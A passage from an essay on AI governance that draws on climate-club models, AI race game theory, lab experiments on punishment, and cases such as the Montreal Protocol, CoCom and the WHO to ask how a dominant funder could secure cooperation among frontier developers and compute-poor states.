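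Nordhaus also considered a narrower tariff, based only on the carbon emitted in making each import, and found that it did little to increase participation. The United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, for example, so such a tariff would barely affect its coal-fired power stations. Similarly, a developer would have less reason to cooperate if a government barred only its untested model than if the government restricted all the developer's sales.

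The model relies on generous assumptions. It assumes that the club first changes international trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation. It also assumes that countries care only about national income, and that members keep their promises and make no payments to each other. The model leaves out catastrophic thresholds, which Nordhaus says would raise a different set of problems. Those problems may be the most important ones for AI. Nordhaus presents the club as an extended example and warns that it could endanger the trading system.

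The assumption that punishing outsiders benefits the punisher is probably the hardest to transfer to AI. In Nordhaus's model, an extra 1% American tariff on Chinese goods raises American income by 0.1%, because Chinese exporters absorb part of it. But when the United States withholds chips, its companies lose sales. A special tax on AI services from developers that refuse joint testing would be closer to Nordhaus's tariff, since it would raise revenue. It would also give the club's members a reason to welcome some rivals staying outside.

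### Rewards and punishments in a race

Unlike climate treaties, an AI race might have a winner. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, model a race between two developers. In each round, a developer plays SAFE, which costs money and moves it forward at speed 1, or UNSAFE, which is free and moves it at a higher speed, *s*. Both earn a little each round, in proportion to their speed. The first to reach the target wins a large prize, which they share if they arrive together. With probability *p*, an unsafe winner suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained.

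The model then puts many such developers together, 100 in the simulations, and lets them imitate whoever is doing better. When the prize is large enough, two conditions determine what happens. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

But safe behaviour spreads through the population only if

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

The 3 appears because an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against another unsafe one. A safe developer wins half the prize against another safe one and nothing otherwise. Across the two kinds of rival, the unsafe developer therefore collects three times as much, before allowing for speed and disaster. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the outcomes are:

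| Chance of disaster | Better for the developers | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | UNSAFE | UNSAFE |
| 33% to 78% | SAFE | UNSAFE |
| Above 78% | SAFE | SAFE |

Intervention is needed only in the middle range. Copying a rival's last move can sustain cooperation in many repeated games, but it does not help here, because a developer that starts safe falls one round behind an unsafe rival and never catches up. Repeated dealings may therefore not be enough to sustain cooperation, although this result depends on the race having a definite finish.

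In Han and colleagues' model, punishers and rewarders always play SAFE and give up some of their own speed to change a rival's. A punisher slows down a rival that was unsafe in the previous round, for instance by refusing to share research with it, while a rewarder speeds up a rival that was safe.

Punishment can work in the middle range even when it is very inefficient. Suppose a punisher slows its unsafe rival by 1.5 and itself by the same amount. Neither can then move forward, so the unsafe developer never wins the prize. Punishers that meet each other still finish the race and share the prize, so safe behaviour spreads throughout the middle range. This works only if the punisher can tolerate making no progress.

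A reward has to increase the recipient's speed by more than the rewarder gives up. If a rewarder gives up 1.5 units of speed to increase a safe rival's by 3, rewarders can spread among unsafe developers once the chance of disaster exceeds about 44%, instead of 78%. But safe developers that accept rewards and never give any do better still, so they replace the rewarders. Unsafe developers can then return, and the cycle repeats. In most of the middle-range cases that Han and colleagues simulated, punishment reduced unsafe behaviour at least as well as reward.

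Rewards fail in Han and colleagues' model largely because each developer leaves the others to pay for them. An outside payer would remove that problem and the opening it gives unsafe developers. This is the strongest argument for a dominant funder that can be drawn from the model, but Han and colleagues neither make it nor test it, and they leave incentives from institutions to future work.

The reward is speed, which is awkward for AI safety. In the last example, two rewarders each advance at 2.5, faster than the unsafe developers they replaced. A funder that gave careful developers extra computing power would similarly be rewarding them with speed. That might be a sensible way to promote testing, but it would defeat the purpose of pacing.

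### When punishment does too much

A punishment that harms its target severely and the punisher little can also make developers play SAFE when the chance of disaster is below 33%. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation because, in the model, the developers would all be better off taking the risk. Rewards do not have this effect. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and that sanctions may work better once the risk is clearly high.

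The 33% threshold is hard to accept as a guide to public policy because it assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that caused it. If a disaster also harmed other people by ten times what two safe developers would earn together, safe development would become the better choice at about 4%, and the range in which punishment suppresses useful speed would be very small. In Fudenberg and Koh's more recent model, the harm already extends beyond the firm that caused the disaster, because a disaster ends both firms' profits.

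Han and colleagues also let inspectors sometimes catch an unsafe developer and take everything it earned in that round, but this did not change their results. In their simulations, a round is worth 4 units to the two developers together and the prize is worth 10,000, so losing one round's income matters little to a developer. This is a reason to doubt that fines based on current revenue, such as the EU's 3% of annual turnover, would deter a company that expects to win something much larger. A penalty that delays the company may deter it more.

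One way to avoid over-regulation is to punish only developers that break a voluntary commitment. In *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, Han (2022) finds that this greatly reduces unsafe behaviour in the middle range without suppressing useful risk-taking. Punishing every unsafe developer also reduces unsafe behaviour in that range, but it suppresses useful risk-taking.

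The White House Accord already contains promises, so a government could add penalties for breaking them. But a company that knows it will be punished for breaking a promise may decline to make one. A dominant funder could reward companies for signing, for example with access to computing power, and penalize only signatories that break their promises.

### What people do in the laboratory

The best-known laboratory evidence on punishment comes from an experiment that the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2000. They put people in groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens a round. Each token contributed to a common project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. These are the same incentives as in the four-developer example.

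Contributions fell towards zero over ten rounds when players had no way to punish free riders, but rose when players could pay to reduce each other's earnings. In groups that stayed together for all ten rounds, about 80% of players were contributing everything by the end. The option to punish raised contributions more than self-interest would predict, because punishing costs money and a selfish player would leave it to others.

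In Fehr and Gächter's 2002 follow-up experiment, the groups changed after every round and no two players met twice, so a punisher could never benefit from a free rider's better behaviour later. Many players still punished, paying one unit to take away three. At that rate, a punisher would pay 2 units to cancel the 6 that a hold-out saves in the four-developer example.

Anger probably explains much of this punishment, and organisations might not act the same way. A company's board has to justify to its shareholders the cost of punishing a rival. Governments do sometimes punish others at their own expense, but they may be slower to act than students in an experiment.

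The players in these experiments could not retaliate against those who punished them. Nikos Nikiforakis allowed retaliation in an experiment published in 2008. People retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments, cooperators became less willing to punish, and cooperation broke down. Groups ended up with less than those that had no punishment at all. This result matters a great deal for sanctions between the United States and China, which can both retaliate, and much less for a government that fines a company under its own laws.

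### Institutions that people join voluntarily

Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl tested an arrangement closer to a treaty in 2009. Players first chose whether to join an organisation that would make its members contribute. The volunteers then had to agree unanimously to set it up, and anyone outside could still contribute nothing.

With four players and the same return of 0.4, three members could gain by going ahead without the fourth, as in the table of coalitions, so self-interested players should often form organisations of three. But most of the organisations that players set up included all four. When someone stayed out, the others tended to vote the organisation down, giving up their own gains.

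Refusing to go ahead, though apparently wasteful, can give the fourth player a reason to join. In the developers' case, a developer that stays out gets 12 if the other three carry on and nothing if they refuse. If it expects them to refuse, it does better to join and collect 6. This may be why the players did better than the theory of small coalitions suggests.

Requiring everyone to join also makes an agreement fragile when one party will not join on any terms. If American developers refused to slow down unless every Chinese developer did too, a single hold-out in either country could stop the arrangement. A dominant funder might then do most good by paying the last participant to join, even at a high price, since the others' cooperation depends on that participant.

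### A group with one large contributor

The closest laboratory test of a dominant contributor is a 2009 study by Ernesto Reuben and Arno Riedl. They compared ordinary groups with groups that Olson called privileged, in which one member would contribute unprompted. In some groups of each kind, players could punish one another.

Privileged groups were worse than ordinary groups at using punishment to get everyone else to contribute. Players aimed less of their punishment at the worst free riders, and the free riders they punished increased their contributions by less than those punished in ordinary groups. Reuben and Riedl concluded that being privileged helps a group less than it first appears.

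One plausible reason is that unequal gains make it less clear what a fair contribution would be. A small member may feel that whoever benefits most should pay most, and the others may partly agree. Similarly, if a rich state paid for most AI safety work, smaller developers might come to see safety as that state's job, and their rivals might hesitate to criticise them for it.

The experiment counts against relying on a generous leader to inspire the rest, but it is less informative about a funder with leverage. The large contributor in a privileged group had more to gain from the public good, while the dominant funder in hegemonic theory also has more power to reward and punish. Such a funder could make payments conditional from the start instead of contributing first and hoping others would follow.

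### From students to developers

The experiments match the real setting fairly well in group size, since laboratory groups of four are about as large as the group of leading developers. Han and colleagues' model is less realistic because its developers learn over many races by copying successful competitors, while real developers may have only one race that matters and no chance to learn from how it ends.

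Cooperation is easy to observe in these models and experiments, but that is true of only some AI safety measures. Fehr and Gächter showed players exactly what each member of their group had contributed. The climate club can check a country's carbon price, and developers in the race model always know whether their rival was safe in the last round. Joint testing is almost as easy to check. Pacing is harder to check, so punishment for secret racing would come late and would sometimes hit the wrong company.

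Experiments differ from frontier AI development most in their stakes. A punished student loses pocket money and can behave better in the next round. A frontier developer that cooperates when others do not might permanently lose its position, and one that is punished may have little time to change course. Han and colleagues' results suggest that as the prize grows, money matters less and control over developers' speed matters more. If so, a state would do better to control access to chips and computing power than to impose fines. A foundation can do neither, so its subsidies are likely to work best on measures that barely affect who wins, such as joint testing and published research.

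## What past agreements with a dominant funder show

Political scientists have spent decades testing whether cooperation between states rises and falls with the strength of a dominant power. Most of their tests concern trade, because trade figures go back to the nineteenth century.

### Two centuries of trade

Krasner's *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (1976) measured trade openness by tariffs, the ratio of trade to national income, and how concentrated rich states' trade was within their own regional blocs. It measured power by income per head, the size of the economy, and shares of world trade and foreign investment.

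Three periods fit the theory. Tariffs fell from 1820 to 1879 as Britain gained power, rose slowly from 1880 to 1900 as it declined, and fell again under American leadership from 1945 to 1960. The years from 1900 to 1913 do not fit, because trade grew while Britain was still declining, perhaps because European lenders were financing that trade. The interwar years do not fit either, and after 1960 the American lead shrank without any clear return to protection. Even at its peak, Britain could not persuade or force the United States to cut its tariffs, because the American economy was already larger than Britain's by 1860. A dominant state may therefore have little influence over a country with an economy as large as its own.

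The 1970s and 1980s were a harder test of the theory. Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner had all predicted that the trading system would become less open and less stable as American power declined. Webb and Krasner checked this prediction in 1989.

| US share of | Mid-1950s | 1970 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the industrialised OECD countries | 57.7% | 40.4% | 39.8% |
| World trade | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.9% |
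| World monetary reserves | 42.4% | 15.5% | 14.0% |

Trade grew by 6.0% a year in the 1970s while output grew by 4.3%, and tariffs between rich countries fell until they hardly mattered. But non-tariff barriers spread, from covering 20% of the manufactured goods consumed in OECD countries in 1980 to 30% by 1983. Nobody had comparable figures for the 1950s, so it is unclear whether protection as a whole had increased.

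The theory's survival depends on whether the United States was still a hegemon in 1986. Webb and Krasner also considered the defence that policies lag behind changes in power, but noted that nobody had analysed such lags systematically. A third defence is that a leader matters mainly in a crisis. The United States did keep its market open and lend to indebted countries in the early 1980s, as Kindleberger argued a stabiliser should.

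Researchers also disagreed about how to measure dominance. Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and International Trade*, used an index that runs from 0, when all the major powers are equal, to 1, when one of them has all the power. Four developers with equal shares of an industry would score 0, and if one had 70% and the others 10% each, they would score 0.6. Mansfield found that trade was highest when power was either fairly evenly spread or highly concentrated, and lowest in between. This counts against the claim that openness needs a hegemon, but it is close to what Krasner expected. Krasner thought that many small, advanced states would also trade freely, while a few very large states at different levels of development would not. The United States and China are probably closer to the second case.

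Other studies put more weight on ordinary economic causes, such as recessions and industries with too much capacity. Stone and colleagues describe the results of the trade tests as mixed. The tests also provide less evidence about public goods than the researchers who ran them hoped, because open trade is partly a club good. As Hausken and Plumper point out, a country can shut another out of its market, though at some cost.

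Individual agreements show more clearly what a funder did and how others responded. All three cases below had a large funder, so they cannot show how the same measures would have fared without one.

### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans, foams and cleaning fluids. They destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s. Members later tightened this to an almost complete phase-out by 1996. The treaty could not take effect until at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no country had to act alone.

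The United States had reason to cut CFCs even if other countries did not. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had cut CFCs alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. These figures are very uncertain because they put a money value on deaths more than a century away, but even a tenth of the smaller benefit would have covered the cost. International politics is unlikely to produce a closer match to what Olson called a privileged group, in which at least one member gains enough to provide the shared benefit alone.

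Developing countries had less to gain. They used few CFCs but expected to need many more as their people bought refrigerators. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, but China and India also wanted rich countries to pay for the change. The US government at first opposed a new fund and dropped its opposition only shortly before a meeting in London in June 1990.

That meeting created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, plus $40 million if China joined and another $40 million if India did. The contributors had in effect made a public offer to the two most important hold-outs, and both accepted, China in June 1991 and India in June 1992. The United States' share of the resulting $240 million was about a quarter, or $60 million, which was trivial compared with the expected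 benefit.

Rich countries contribute to the Fund according to a scale based on the one for United Nations dues. The Fund's budgets since 1991 total more than $5 billion, and the budget for 2024–26 was a record $965 million. The largest contributor cannot dictate how the Fund spends its money. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on its executive committee, and if they cannot reach a consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group.

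Countries that stayed out of the treaty also faced trade restrictions. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export to them. Unlike a Chinese developer facing American chip controls, a non-member could escape these limits by showing that it met the treaty's targets.

Every member of the United Nations has now joined the Montreal Protocol, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals that it originally controlled. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

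It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the money. China joined a year after the Fund was agreed and 18 months after the import ban began. India joined six months before the export ban. Either the money or the trade limits could explain these dates, and the two incentives probably reinforced each other. Barrett gives the trade limits much of the credit for bringing countries in. The limits had an unusual advantage in that each new member left outsiders with fewer places to buy or sell CFCs.

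Substitutes made it easier to phase out CFCs. DuPont, an American company that produced about a quarter of the world's CFCs, supported international limits from 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it could hope to sell the replacements. Some electronics companies found they could save money by cleaning circuit boards without CFCs. If the substitutes had cost ten times as much, the Fund would have needed far more money and the producers would have fought the limits harder.

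Cheating still occurred. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and a year later another team traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government then took action against illegal producers, and emissions fell. Scientists could detect the emissions without entering any factory, because CFCs stay in the air for decades and monitoring stations around the world can measure them, but it still took them several years to notice the increase.

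### Export controls during the Cold War

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) tried to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc and later China. The United States and six western European countries began its work in January 1950. Other allies joined over the next few years, including West Germany in 1950 and Japan in 1953. CoCom had no treaty and could not punish anyone. Its members met in secret in Paris, agreed on lists of goods to restrict, and decided on exceptions unanimously.

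The United States first used Marshall Plan aid to win support for its export controls. *Economic Statecraft during the Cold War* describes how European countries had to impose similar bans to keep receiving the aid, although some had traded with the East for centuries. Seppain (1992) finds a close link between the export controls and Congress's approval of the aid. In 1951 Congress made the threat explicit in the Battle Act, which called for ending aid to any country that sold restricted goods to the communist bloc.

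The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, argued in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) that this economic leverage created CoCom and held it together in its early years. The office compared American aid with the trade that Europe stood to lose.

| Millions of dollars | 1949 | 1951 | 1953 | 1955 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economic and military aid to western Europe | 6,276 | 2,872 | 4,132 | 2,008 |
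| Western Europe's trade with eastern Europe | 1,844 | 1,756 | 1,700 | 2,458 |

By 1955 western Europe's trade with the East was worth more than American aid, but this comparison understates American leverage, because most of the trade was legal and only part of its value was profit. Western Europe's exports to the East were about $1.1 billion that year. If selling forbidden goods had raised those exports by a fifth, and a fifth of the extra sales had been profit, western Europe would have earned about $44 million and put $2 billion of aid at risk.

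The harder problem was making the threat believable. By 1955 more than three quarters of the aid was military, so cutting it would have weakened the allies the United States was arming against the Soviet Union. The Battle Act let the President make exceptions, and successive administrations did. No country ever lost aid under the Act. The Office of Technology Assessment thought it unclear whether this was because the threat had worked or because officials wanted to avoid a confrontation.

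Mastanduno (1988), in *Trade as a strategic weapon*, gives the threat much less credit. In early 1950 the Commerce and Defense Departments, frustrated with the allies, suggested coercing them if high-level talks failed. The State Department opposed this, and its view became American policy. Norway, Denmark and Belgium were especially wary of a trade war, because the Germans had overrun them a few years earlier and Soviet forces could now reach them. American officials also knew that Europe's recovery depended partly on eastern supplies. They estimated that western Europe would have to import $5–6 billion of goods from the East during the Marshall Plan.

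The Korean War, which began in June 1950, made the allies more afraid of Soviet attack and more willing to restrict trade. CoCom's embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952. When the fighting ended, the British government pressed for large cuts, and in 1954 the members reduced the embargo list from 270 items to 167 and two lesser lists by even more. In return, the allies tacitly agreed to enforce the remaining controls better. American aid was still larger than Europe's eastern trade that year, so falling aid alone cannot explain why the members loosened the embargo, and the change in the perceived threat fits the dates better.

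ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* also attributes American leverage partly to something other than money, namely the allies' trust in American security guarantees. That trust would have been difficult to buy, and the United States could easily have lost it.

CoCom outlived the aid by decades. The Office of Technology Assessment found in 1979 that European countries and Japan still considered it useful, although the United States no longer had any financial hold over them. The embargo list settled at around 150 items. But members asked for more and more exceptions, and the value of those CoCom approved rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. About half of the approved cases in the 1970s came from the United States, even though it had a reputation for wanting the strictest controls. American companies led the world in computers, so they had the most to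 sell. When a leader asks others for restraint but exempts its own companies, the others have good reason to seek exceptions too.

The allies continued to disagree about how much trade to restrict. American officials generally wanted broader controls, and trade with the East was one of the most divisive issues in the alliance, according to Mastanduno's *CoCom and American Export Control Policy* (1990). Every member could veto an export, and the United States used its veto most often, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan withdrew the measures within months.

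The United States did better when it could threaten to cut off access to its own market. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, secretly sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers, in a deal worth about $17 million. The sale became public only in 1987. Congress then barred the company's products from the United States for three years, and Japan tightened its export laws, but the Soviet navy already had the machines.

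When CoCom closed in March 1994, its members still had the means to continue it, but the Soviet Union had collapsed and they no longer had a common enemy.

### When the largest contributor leaves

The World Health Organization (WHO) shows what may happen when the leading funder leaves altogether. President Trump gave notice of US withdrawal on 20 January 2025. He had also given notice in 2020, but Joe Biden cancelled it before it took effect.

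Before it withdrew, the United States supplied about 18% of the World Health Organization's funding. In 2022–23 it gave about $1.3 billion, most of it voluntarily and for programmes it had chosen. A member that does not pay its dues can lose its vote, but a country that has decided to leave will hardly care about losing it. The United States did not pay its dues for 2024 and 2025, about $260 million, and completed its withdrawal on 22 January 2026.

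The WHO's members cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. The WHO halved its senior management team. In November 2025 it expected to lose 2,371 of its 9,401 posts by mid-2026 through departures, retirements and dismissals. It still had to find about $1 billion, roughly a quarter of the reduced budget.

Some World Health Organization (WHO) programmes depended on the United States much more than the WHO as a whole did. The United States provided all the central funding, about $8 million a year, for a network of more than 700 laboratories that tracks measles and rubella. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who heads the WHO, warned in March 2025 that the network might soon close. Several governments could easily have shared the cost, but none had needed to while the United States was paying.

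Other members replaced part of the money. At a meeting in May 2025, they agreed to raise their dues by 20%, which was expected to bring in about $90 million a year. China promised $500 million over five years. Even if all of China's money comes on top of its dues, the increase and China's promise together add about $190 million a year, less than a third of what the United States had been giving. Governments and foundations pledged at least $210 million more at the same meeting.

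The first American threat to leave led to the increase in dues. In 2022 members decided to raise dues in stages until they covered half of the core budget, so that the organisation would rely less on donations. Members had therefore done much of the bargaining before the United States gave its second notice of withdrawal.

Cooperation also continued on matters that needed little immediate funding. In May 2025 the members adopted an agreement on preparing for pandemics by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, while the United States sent no delegation. They postponed talks on its most disputed part, which covers sharing samples of dangerous germs and the vaccines made from them. Argentina announced that it would follow the United States in leaving, but most countries stayed.

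The American withdrawal explains only part of the WHO's cuts. Britain, Germany and other European donors were reducing foreign aid at the same time, partly to spend more on defence, so the WHO would have had to economise anyway. Many members are too poor to replace a contribution as large as America's, so the shortfall does not prove that members had been free riding.

### Comparing the cases with AI

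| | Montreal Protocol | CoCom | World Health Organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Rich countries on a fixed scale | The United States, through general aid | All members, with the United States giving most |
| Terms of payment | Extra cost of replacing CFCs | Compliance with the export lists | Mostly for programmes the donor chose |
| Penalty | Limits on trade with non-members | Loss of aid, never imposed | Loss of vote for unpaid dues |
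| Who joined | Every UN member | 17 countries by the end | Nearly every country |
| Result | About 99% phase-out | 44 years of controls, with many exceptions | Smaller budget after the main donor left |
| Other explanations | Cheap substitutes | Fear of the Soviet Union | Aid cuts by other donors |

The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging of the three for AI safety. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, just as a few developers train the most capable models. But those companies could stop selling CFCs and carry on with the rest of their business. A frontier developer that paused would hold back the product that earns most of its revenue and would have no substitute to sell.

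As the ozone treaty gained members, countries outside it lost customers. A pacing agreement has the opposite effect, because a developer outside it gains more with each rival that slows down. A coalition could reverse this incentive only if it controlled something the outsider needed, such as chips or customers.

The sums are very different too. The Multilateral Fund's first budget was $80 million a year for the whole developing world. Even its largest three-year budget is slightly less than the estimated $1 billion cost of a one-month delay at OpenAI. The Fund is therefore a better model for measures with a modest, identifiable cost. For example, a pooled fund could pay smaller developers the extra cost of joint testing, with those developers holding half the votes on its board.

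Verifying compliance with pacing would be more like CoCom's task. A customs officer could not always tell whether a machine tool would make tractors or submarine parts, and an inspector may not be able to tell whether a data centre is serving customers or training a new model. AI training has no equivalent of the monitoring stations that detect CFCs in the air. The Toshiba Machine sale stayed secret for years, whereas the follower in Gan's model could close the gap in less than a year. CoCom's members also had less to gain by cheating than AI developers would, because a forbidden sale brought one company some profit but did not give its country a lasting lead over its allies.

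The greatest difference is that CoCom united allies against a rival, while an agreement to slow AI development would have to include the rival. The United States had leverage over western Europe, but they also shared a fear of the Soviet Union. China has no similar reason to follow the United States. CoCom is therefore better evidence about whether the United States could keep its allies cooperating, for instance on chip exports, than about whether it could get China to join.

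The WHO has far more members than there are frontier developers, and their payments are much easier to verify than compliance with a pacing agreement would be. Leaving also gave the United States no technological lead over the members that stayed, so they had little reason to follow. The largest funder's departure could do much more damage to a pacing agreement, especially if that funder had developers of its own that then began to race.

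The measles network is the closer parallel for testing and incident reporting. It was cheap to run but had a single payer, and an independent AI evaluator that relies on one foundation for most of its budget is in much the same position. The WHO's members took three years to go from their first decision on higher dues to the increase that partly replaced American money. An evaluator may not have that long if its grant ends while it is investigating a dangerous model.

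## How actors with little computing power could be brought in

A state with little computing power has no frontier model to test and no large training run to slow down, so its participation adds little to an agreement among the leading developers. Its participation matters more if it can help a developer avoid the rules or may later become a developer itself.

### When compute-poor actors matter

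Countries that host data centres matter most immediately. Chinese developers already rent chips abroad, and inspectors would need the host government's permission to enter the buildings. A host country could also attract developers by promising not to enforce the rules.

Suppose a developer in the four-developer example can move its training to a host state and escape the penalty of 6.1 half the time. The expected penalty falls to 3.05, while holding out still saves 6, so each developer gains 2.95 by moving. The host could charge the four developers up to 11.8 in total.

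The dominant funder could pay the host 12 to turn these actors away. With two possible hosts, it would have to pay 12 to each, because if only one turned them away, the other would get all the business. With ten hosts the bill would be 120, and raising the penalty to just over 12 would be far cheaper. But few countries have enough chips and electricity to host frontier training, so the funder can concentrate on those.

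There are far more users of open-weight models. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) reports that people in over 150 countries had downloaded models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times by early 2025. Nobody can recall those copies. If someone misuses one, only local authorities may be able to act, though the harm may cross borders.

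Some states could also become frontier developers. Dennis and colleagues named France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as countries whose companies were pursuing frontier capabilities in January 2025. Other states control something developers need. For example, the United States had to coordinate its chip controls with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea because all four are part of the chip supply chain.

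Finally, states with little computing power have most of the votes in the UN General Assembly. Its resolutions affect which rules governments regard as legitimate, though they do not bind developers. A UN report that Dennis and colleagues cite covered seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN. Only the members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, belonged to all seven. 118 countries belonged to none, so they have little reason to defend rules they did not help to write.

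### Sharing technology to prevent a race

By giving a potential rival some technology, a leading state might persuade it not to race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models this bargain between a leader and a laggard. Either state could reach "transformative AI", a breakthrough that gives the first to achieve it a lasting advantage.

In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1 and produces a discovery with probability ν. Each discovery has a probability θ of being the breakthrough, after which the winner gains τ in every period and the other state loses κ. Research can also cause accidents, and one state's research in one period does an expected harm of *h* to each state. An ordinary discovery is worth α per period to the leader if only the leader has it, and α/2 to each state if both have it.

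Under the agreement, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the agreement, both go back to what they would have done without it, which is usually racing.

Sharing beats racing only if both states expect to do better under the agreement. The laggard gets free technology but gives up its chance of winning. The leader is certain to win and avoids the laggard's accidents, but loses half the value of every discovery it shares. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the outcome depends on how many discoveries separate them:

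| Gap | Leader | Laggard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would share | Would rather race | Race |
| 2 | Would share | Would accept | Agreement |
| 3 or more | Would rather race | Would accept | Race |

When the gap is 1, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up, and when the gap is 3, the leader is too likely to win to need the agreement. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

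The laggard's research pays even when it has no hope of winning. If δ is the value of a payoff one period later, such a laggard will do research when

ναδ / (2(1 − δ)) > 1 + *h*.

The left-hand side is the expected value to the laggard of the discoveries from one period's research, and the right-hand side is the cost of that research. In the example, ν = 0.4, α = 0.9, δ = 0.95 and *h* = 0.25, so the laggard spends 1.25 on discoveries worth 3.42. The leader would like the laggard to stop its research, but a leader that cannot lose has a stronger reason to cheat. Withholding one discovery saves the leader 8.55, while the race that follows leaves it only about 6.4 worse off than if it had continued to share.

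Higher stakes can make an agreement easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm from losing, κ, from 4 to 1, the laggard accepts a deal whatever the gap between the two, but the leader never offers one because it no longer fears losing enough.

Most compute-poor states are far behind, so the model offers them less than the paper's title might suggest. A distant laggard gives up without any inducement if ordinary discoveries are worth little, and the leader will not keep its promise to share if they are worth a lot. In an intermediate range, the leader shares with even the most distant laggard, but only to prevent that laggard's accidents. The bargain therefore suits a state with a serious AI programme better than one with hardly any chips.

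### Why cash may not work and cheating may not matter

A laggard that looks ahead will refuse an offer of continuing payments to stay out of the race. The gap would grow until the laggard could no longer catch up, and the leader would then have no reason to keep paying. A single payment at the start does not help either, because the laggard can take the money and race. Shared technology avoids the problem by keeping the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats.

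Sharing has this advantage over cash when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far away. In other cases, Stafford and Trager find that cash works and sharing does not. An outside funder would face much the same temptation as the leader, since it too would gain little by paying a laggard that had no hope of catching up.

A leader can sometimes keep sharing technology with a laggard even if it cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research. Such research costs money and may cause an accident that exposes it, so a laggard that receives free technology may decide against doing its own in secret. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share them on a fixed schedule. However, if the leader has nothing new to share on a due date, the agreement collapses even though nobody has cheated.

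Stafford and Trager's main historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. American and Soviet protection of their allies explains part of this. Some studies also found that countries that received help with civilian nuclear technology were more likely to seek weapons.

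The history of nuclear supply favours conditional help. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most major suppliers began to require recipients to belong to non-proliferation agreements. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found in a 2020 study that this requirement persuaded some states to join. AI would be a harder case because the same general-purpose model can help both a hospital and a weapons programme.

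### What a funder could offer

A benefit can secure lasting cooperation only if the funder can stop providing it after a breach. If a funder pays a host 50 at the start, the host can still open its data centres to rule-breakers the next day and earn another 11.8. A payment of 12 every year, which the funder can stop, gives the host a reason to keep refusing them.

| Inducement | Cost to the funder | Can the funder withdraw it? | Does it help the recipient compete? |
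|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The full amount | Only future payments | Yes, if the recipient can buy chips and hire researchers |
| Computing time | High for training, usually lower for running existing models | Cloud time, but not delivered chips | A lot if it allows training, otherwise little |
| Model access | Running costs and lost sales | Yes, unless the recipient has the weights | Somewhat, especially if the model is good at AI research |
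| Training of evaluators | Low | Salaries and courses, but not skills | Slightly, since evaluators may later work for developers |
| A say in the rules | Little money but some control | Only by excluding a member | Not directly |

Money is the most flexible option for the recipient, which can spend it on clinics or power stations if those matter more than AI. The drawback for the funder is that the recipient could also spend it on a rival AI model.

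The funder can provide enough computing time to run existing models but not to train new ones, and Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could check this by classifying customers' workloads. Chips with built-in controls might eventually do the same for hardware the recipient owns, but they need much more research. The computing power used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million, so giving a poor country even one older frontier model would be a large gift.

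Access to models is cheaper to provide and easy to withdraw. In January 2025, a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. A funder could buy subscriptions at that price for 100,000 teachers, doctors and officials, which would cost $24 million a year. But about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet connection, so some countries would need cables and electricity before they could use the subscriptions.

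*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States could trade AI benefits for safety commitments, suggests offering monitored access to models one to three generations behind the best. This would limit the danger but also weaken the incentive, because a recipient could often download an open-weight model of similar quality without promising anything. The funder would have to offer a better model, or the computing time to run an open-weight one.

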